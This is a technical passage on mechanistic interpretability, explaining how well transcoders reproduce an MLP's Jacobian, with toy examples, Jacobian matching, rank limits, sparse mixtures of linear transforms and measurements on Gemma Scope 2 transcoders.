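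One remedy is to take into account how often features occur together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ from source $i$ to target $j$ by an average of the source's activation, giving more weight to inputs where the target is strongly active:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} .$$

A weight of 2 between features that never occur together then scores 0. For the game feature, this removed many unrelated connections. But a weight of only 0.05 scores 1 if the average is 20, and many tiny weights ended up near the top. Another problem, raised in *Circuit Insights* (2025), is that the score depends on the texts used to compute it and no longer on the weights alone.

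Inhibition is a harder case. If a source feature always keeps its target off, the product $a_i a_j$ is always zero, and so is the score, although the weight has a large effect. A slope has the same blind spot, because it is zero whenever the target is off. Turner and colleagues get around this by recalculating the target's activation without the weight $w$:

$$\Delta f=f-\text{JumpReLU}(r-a_i w),$$

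where $f$ is the target's actual activation and $r$ its raw score. Suppose the threshold is 1, the raw score is −1, and the source contributes −4. The slope gives the source no effect at all. Without its contribution the raw score would be 3, so the target would be on with an activation of 3, and $\Delta f$ is −3.

Turner and colleagues scored weights by their effect on the model's predictions, with this correction for weights that act on features. They could then discard 70% of the weights while raising perplexity by only about 1%, or 85% while raising it by about 7%. But writing out all the products had turned a model with 2.9 million parameters into one with 331 million weights, so even 15% of them is about 50 million, far too many to read.

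Another approach is to limit the connections during training. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, an early-stage project on Pythia-70M, learns which fixed weights to set to zero while it trains the features, so that each feature depends on fewer earlier ones. Many connections made sense, but reconstruction was poor and a large share of features never activated. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", still had 169 incoming connections, mostly from features that seemed to detect "of" in different contexts.

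## Whether a transcoder has the same Jacobian as the MLP

A transcoder's Jacobian comes from its own encoder and decoder weights, and ordinary training never compares it with the MLP's Jacobian. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall et al.) defines the reconstruction loss for its Gemma 3 transcoders as the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output. A transcoder can therefore match the MLP's output while depending on different inputs.

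### Equal outputs, unequal slopes

Suppose a layer computes $y=x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and a replacement computes a staircase with a hundred equal steps. The two outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the layer's slope is 1 everywhere and the staircase's slope is 0 on every step.

The data can also leave the slopes undetermined. If two inputs always rise and fall together in the training text, a replacement can put the slope on the wrong input without increasing its error, as the fitted linear map did in the earlier example.

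Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly a replacement and the original respond to changes, and they stress that equal outputs don't guarantee it. Their graphs include a constant that makes up for the transcoder's error. Because this constant has a slope of zero, it corrects the output without changing the transcoder's Jacobian.

For a small change $\delta$ in the input, the MLP's output changes by $J_{\text{MLP}}\,\delta$ and the transcoder's by $J_{\text{TC}}\,\delta$. Comparing the two Jacobians therefore tests faithfulness for small changes in every direction.

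### Jacobian cosine similarity

The usual score treats each Jacobian as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}.$$

Here $\|A\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A$. Researchers compute the score at each token and average it over many tokens. Like the cosine between two gradients, the score does not depend on overall size.

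The score has a concrete meaning for small changes. If $v$ is a random direction with no preferred orientation, then

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Av)\cdot(Bv)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|Av\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|Bv\|^2}} .$$

If the score is $c$, the transcoder's response to small random changes to the input accounts for at most a fraction $c^2$ of the squared change in the MLP's output, even after the best rescaling. For a score of 0.3, that is at most 9%.

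Many random directions rarely occur in activations from real text, though. A transcoder's Jacobian could match the MLP's more closely along the decoder directions of upstream features, which are the ones that matter for feature-to-feature functions. Multiplying both Jacobians by $E_{\text{act}}$ and $D_{\text{act}}$ before taking the cosine would test this, but the comparisons below use the full Jacobians.

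### A feature for one data point

In a note from August 2025, Olah built a small example in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism. The layer to imitate takes the absolute value of each input separately, which two ReLU neurons per input can do exactly:

$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder learns these same ReLU units almost exactly when trained on this data with a sparsity penalty.

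Olah then repeated one data point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, many times in the training data. The true layer doesn't treat $p$ specially, but the transcoder learned a feature that does:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b).$$

The sparsity penalty favors the new feature because it produces the whole output at $p$ by itself, whereas the correct mechanism needs three active features, one for each nonzero input. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that the product of the two controls whether such a feature forms. The effect was barely present when the repeated point made up 5% of the data. The transcoder still had features for the three separate inputs, but training had rotated them so that they stayed off at $p$.

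Taking $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$ shows what goes wrong. At $p$ the feature's activation is $3-2=1$, so the output is correct. For the first three inputs and outputs, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{true}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{TC}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The other inputs are zero at $p$, where the absolute value has a corner and no defined slope. Lowering the first input to 0.9 should change only the first output. In the transcoder, all three outputs fall to 0.9, as if each output depended on every input. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is 0.58, although the MLP and the transcoder have identical outputs at $p$.

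A more selective feature makes the Jacobian mismatch larger. The feature gives the right output at $p$ only if $b=3\lambda-1$, so it is on only when the first three inputs add up to more than $3-1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=5$ this cutoff is 2.8, very close to the sum of 3 at $p$, and all nine slopes are 5 instead of 1. The cosine stays at 0.58 because scaling all the slopes equally doesn't change it.

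To detect these features automatically, Olah takes a feature's contribution at $p$ along the direction of $p$ and subtracts its largest contribution to any one of the three outputs. The result is $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73, for the feature above and zero for a correct feature that handles one input.

Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. Both conditions for it are present there, since web text contains many repeated passages and transcoder training rewards sparsity. But the real MLP may also have memorised a repeated passage, in which case a transcoder feature for that passage would be correct. Olah also points out that each transcoder has to reproduce the true activations after a single layer, so it can't replace the whole model's computation with a completely different one.

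### Training on the slopes as well

An obvious remedy is to add the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 .$$

Olah calls this Jacobian matching. Doing it directly would take an extremely large amount of compute. The inputs and outputs of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B have length 2,560, so its Jacobian at each token has about 6.6 million entries.

Random vectors make it affordable. Let $D$ be the difference between the Jacobians, and let $v$ be a vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $\mathbb{E}[vv^{\top}]$ is the identity matrix, and

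$$\mathbb{E}\|Dv\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top}D^{\top}D\,v\big]=\operatorname{tr}(D^{\top}D)=\|D\|_F^2 .$$

One only needs the two products $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ and $J_{\text{TC}}v$, which software can calculate without ever constructing the matrices.

In the example above, $D$ has zeros on its diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so $\|D\|_F^2=6$. If each entry of $v$ is randomly 1 or −1, there are eight possible vectors. $\|Dv\|^2$ is 12 for the two vectors whose entries all have the same sign and 4 for the other six. The average is $(2\times12+6\times4)/8=6$, which equals $\|D\|_F^2$. A single random vector gives a noisy estimate, but training averages over many.

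Adding this penalty in the toy problem removed the feature for $p$. The features for the three separate inputs came back into use, though they remained slightly rotated.

Olah also describes a loophole, known as gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks. Training can produce features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. For example, a feature with an activation of 0.001 could add 2 to some slope while barely affecting the output or the $L_1$ penalty, which adds up the activations. The Jacobians would then match better even though the transcoder hadn't learned the right mechanism. A penalty based on the tanh of the activation helps considerably, because it is closer to counting the active features. Another option is to penalise each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is easy to calculate as the norm of its input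 weights times the norm of its output weights.

### Why a perfect match may be the wrong goal

Even a good transcoder may need to leave out part of the MLP's Jacobian. Models probably represent more features than they have neurons (superposition), so each neuron helps represent several features. Olah considers one active feature that uses ten neurons. The true Jacobian should then have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons help represent. (A singular value measures how strongly a matrix responds along one of a set of perpendicular input directions.) The small ones are side effects of sharing neurons, and an explanation of the layer would be clearer without them.

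If the large singular value is 1 and the nine small ones are 0.2, a transcoder that captures only the large one scores $1/\sqrt{1+9\times0.04}=0.86$. With thousands of neurons, the many small values could add up to much more, and an ideal transcoder might score far lower. This is Olah's intuition rather than a measurement, but it means a score below 1 isn't a failure in itself and has to be compared with the score that was achievable.

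### The limit set by rank

Each active transcoder feature adds a term of rank 1 to the Jacobian, because it responds to only one input direction. With $k$ active features, the rank is therefore at most $k$, however wide the dictionary is. This limit does not apply to the skip transcoder of Paulo and colleagues, whose Jacobian also includes a fixed matrix that can have any rank.

In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed another way around it. They replace the MLP with a collection of matrices, only a few of which are active on any input:

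$$f(x)=\sum_t \varphi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x .$$

The vector $e_t$ and the bias $b_t$ determine when transform $t$ is active and how strongly. $V_t$ compresses the input to $r_t$ numbers, and $U_t$ expands these to the length of the output. By the product rule, transform $t$ contributes

$$U_t\Big[\varphi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,V_t+\varphi'(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,V_t\,x\,e_t^{\top}\Big]$$

to the Jacobian. This has rank at most $r_t$, because everything passes through $U_t$. In the version that worked best on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ranks ran from 32 to 512. Ten active transforms can then give a Jacobian of rank 320 or more, against 10 for ten transcoder features.

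On the 18-layer research model from *Circuit Tracing*, the mixtures had a substantially higher Jacobian cosine similarity than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The researchers attribute the advantage to rank. They show the scores only in a chart.

However, counting active units favors the mixtures, because a transform of rank 512 counts as one unit, just like a transcoder feature, but can carry hundreds of times as much information about how the output responds. The researchers could interpret when a transform was active about as easily as when a transcoder feature was, but what the transform did was harder to interpret. Comparing the two methods at equal Jacobian rank would show how much of the mixtures' advantage remains.

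A second result is more worrying for transcoders, because their Jacobians appeared to match the MLP's less well as the transcoders got larger, while the mixtures' scores were more stable. Rank can't explain this decline when the number of active features is fixed, because the limit on rank depends on that number, not on dictionary size. One possible explanation is that a larger dictionary has room for more features like Olah's, each specific to a few inputs. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders split addition into lookup-table entries, such as a feature for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", but they don't test whether such features caused the decline.

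Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar architecture, in which each unit applies a full-rank matrix to the MLP's hidden activations. They make the corresponding point about outputs, that a transcoder's output with $K$ active features always lies in a $K$-dimensional subspace. In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, their layers reproduced the original MLPs more accurately than transcoders or skip transcoders at equal sparsity. This is evidence about outputs, which can be accurate even when the slopes are wrong, as Olah's example shows.

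### Transcoders compared with the strongest neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski published the most detailed measurements of transcoder Jacobians. They tested six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, a sparser "small" one and a denser "big" one for each of three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters). At each token in 64 passages of web text, they compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the exact Jacobian of the gated MLP.

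They also tried a simple alternative. If the transcoder had $k$ active features at a token, they kept the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute activations and set the others to zero. Each gated neuron contributes a term of rank 1, as a transcoder feature does, so both methods give a Jacobian of rank at most $k$.

In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the neurons in all six cases. For layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter model, which has 34 layers, the paper gives exact scores for the Gemma Scope transcoders and for several that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves:

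| Transcoder | Active features | Output variance explained | Jacobian cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, small | 47 | 84% | 0.202 |
| Gemma Scope, big | 154 | 89% | 0.296 |
| TopK | 64 | 83% | 0.276 |
| TopK | 32 | 81% | 0.225 |
| TopK, encoder started at neuron directions | 32 | 79% | 0.238 |

The big Gemma Scope transcoder explains 89% of the variance in the MLP's output, but its score of 0.296 means it accounts for at most 9% of the squared response to small random changes in the input. For the small transcoder, the figures are 84% and at most 4%. The two columns treat the normalization step after the MLP differently. That could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

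The last two rows show that starting the encoder at the directions of the MLP's neurons made the outputs slightly less accurate and the slopes slightly more accurate. The difference in slopes is small, but two other training methods that tie features to neurons had the same two effects.

How high could a transcoder have scored? The best approximation to a matrix at rank $k$ keeps its $k$ largest singular values $\sigma_i$ and drops the rest, which gives a cosine of

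$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}} .$$

If the MLP in layer 22 responded equally strongly in all 2,560 directions, this ceiling would be only 0.14 for 47 active features and 0.25 for 154. The measured scores are higher, so the MLP must respond more strongly in some directions than in others. Shabalin and Piotrowski plot the actual ceilings but don't give their values. They say that the strongest neurons get most of the way to the ceiling and that reaching it would gain little.

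If the usual gap of 0.1 to 0.2 holds in layer 22, the neurons there score about 0.4 to 0.5 at the density of the big transcoder, which scores 0.3. Most of the transcoder's shortfall from 1 then comes from the limit on rank, which applies to any method with so few active units. Some of what the limit excludes may be the kind of side effect that Olah would leave out. The remaining 0.1 to 0.2 of the shortfall is due to the transcoder itself, because the neurons do better with the same rank.

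The comparison favors the neurons in two ways. A gated neuron's slope can point in a different input direction at each token, depending on $g$ and $u$, whereas a transcoder feature always uses the same encoder vector. The kept neurons' terms are also parts of the true Jacobian, so the only error comes from the omitted terms. These advantages make the neurons' better result less surprising, but it is still a problem for anyone who chose a transcoder to get the right slopes.

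### Which features supply the match

Many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder each have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding directions of one neuron. In the late layers of the 4-billion-parameter model, such features make up 7% of the small transcoder's dictionary but 53% of its active features.

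The neuron features account for nearly all of the agreement between the Jacobians. In layer 22, the whole transcoder scores about 0.3, and the neuron features alone score the same. The remaining features alone score about 0.05. The pattern is similar in all six transcoders. The remaining features score around 0.1 in most layers and higher in the last few, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know why the scores rise there.

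Training may explain part of this. In a TopK transcoder that they trained, the encoder vectors of neuron features moved completely away from their random starting points, but those of the other features still had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs at the end of training. A feature's encoder vector determines which input changes it responds to, so a partly random encoder would give partly random slopes. But this can't fully explain the result for Gemma Scope, whose transcoders use JumpReLU, because in a comparable JumpReLU transcoder most features that were ever active had moved substantially.

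Not all of the other features are arbitrary. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features from different random starts, about 67,000 features recurred, and only about 13,000 were copies of neurons. They also found TopK features that activate specifically on the word "red", while the closest neuron also responds to "transparent". Combining four neurons reproduces the decoder of one such feature with a cosine of 0.85. These features may describe something real about when the MLP produces a given output but misrepresent its slopes.

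### Small changes and larger interventions

The skip connection probably explains much of the gap between a Jacobian score of 0.3 and the cosine of about 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found between predicted and actual changes one layer after an intervention. It carries a change forward in both the original and replacement models, whatever the MLP does. Suppose the carried change has length 1, the original MLP and its replacement each add a response of length 0.6 perpendicular to it, and the cosine between the two responses is 0.3. The total changes then have a cosine of $(1+0.36\times0.3)/1.36$, or 0.81. The two measurements also used different models, and Ameisen and colleagues changed features instead of moving in random directions.

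Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only slopes, and they list the lack of intervention tests as a limitation. A transcoder with inaccurate slopes could still predict the effect of a large change fairly well. For example, the staircase has a slope of 0 on every step, but it predicts almost exactly how much the output changes when the input moves from 0.2 to 0.8.

Cross-layer transcoders can also fail by collapsing several steps of computation into one. In a 2026 toy experiment, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output of a two-step network without activating any second-layer features, so a circuit drawn from it would omit the intermediate step.
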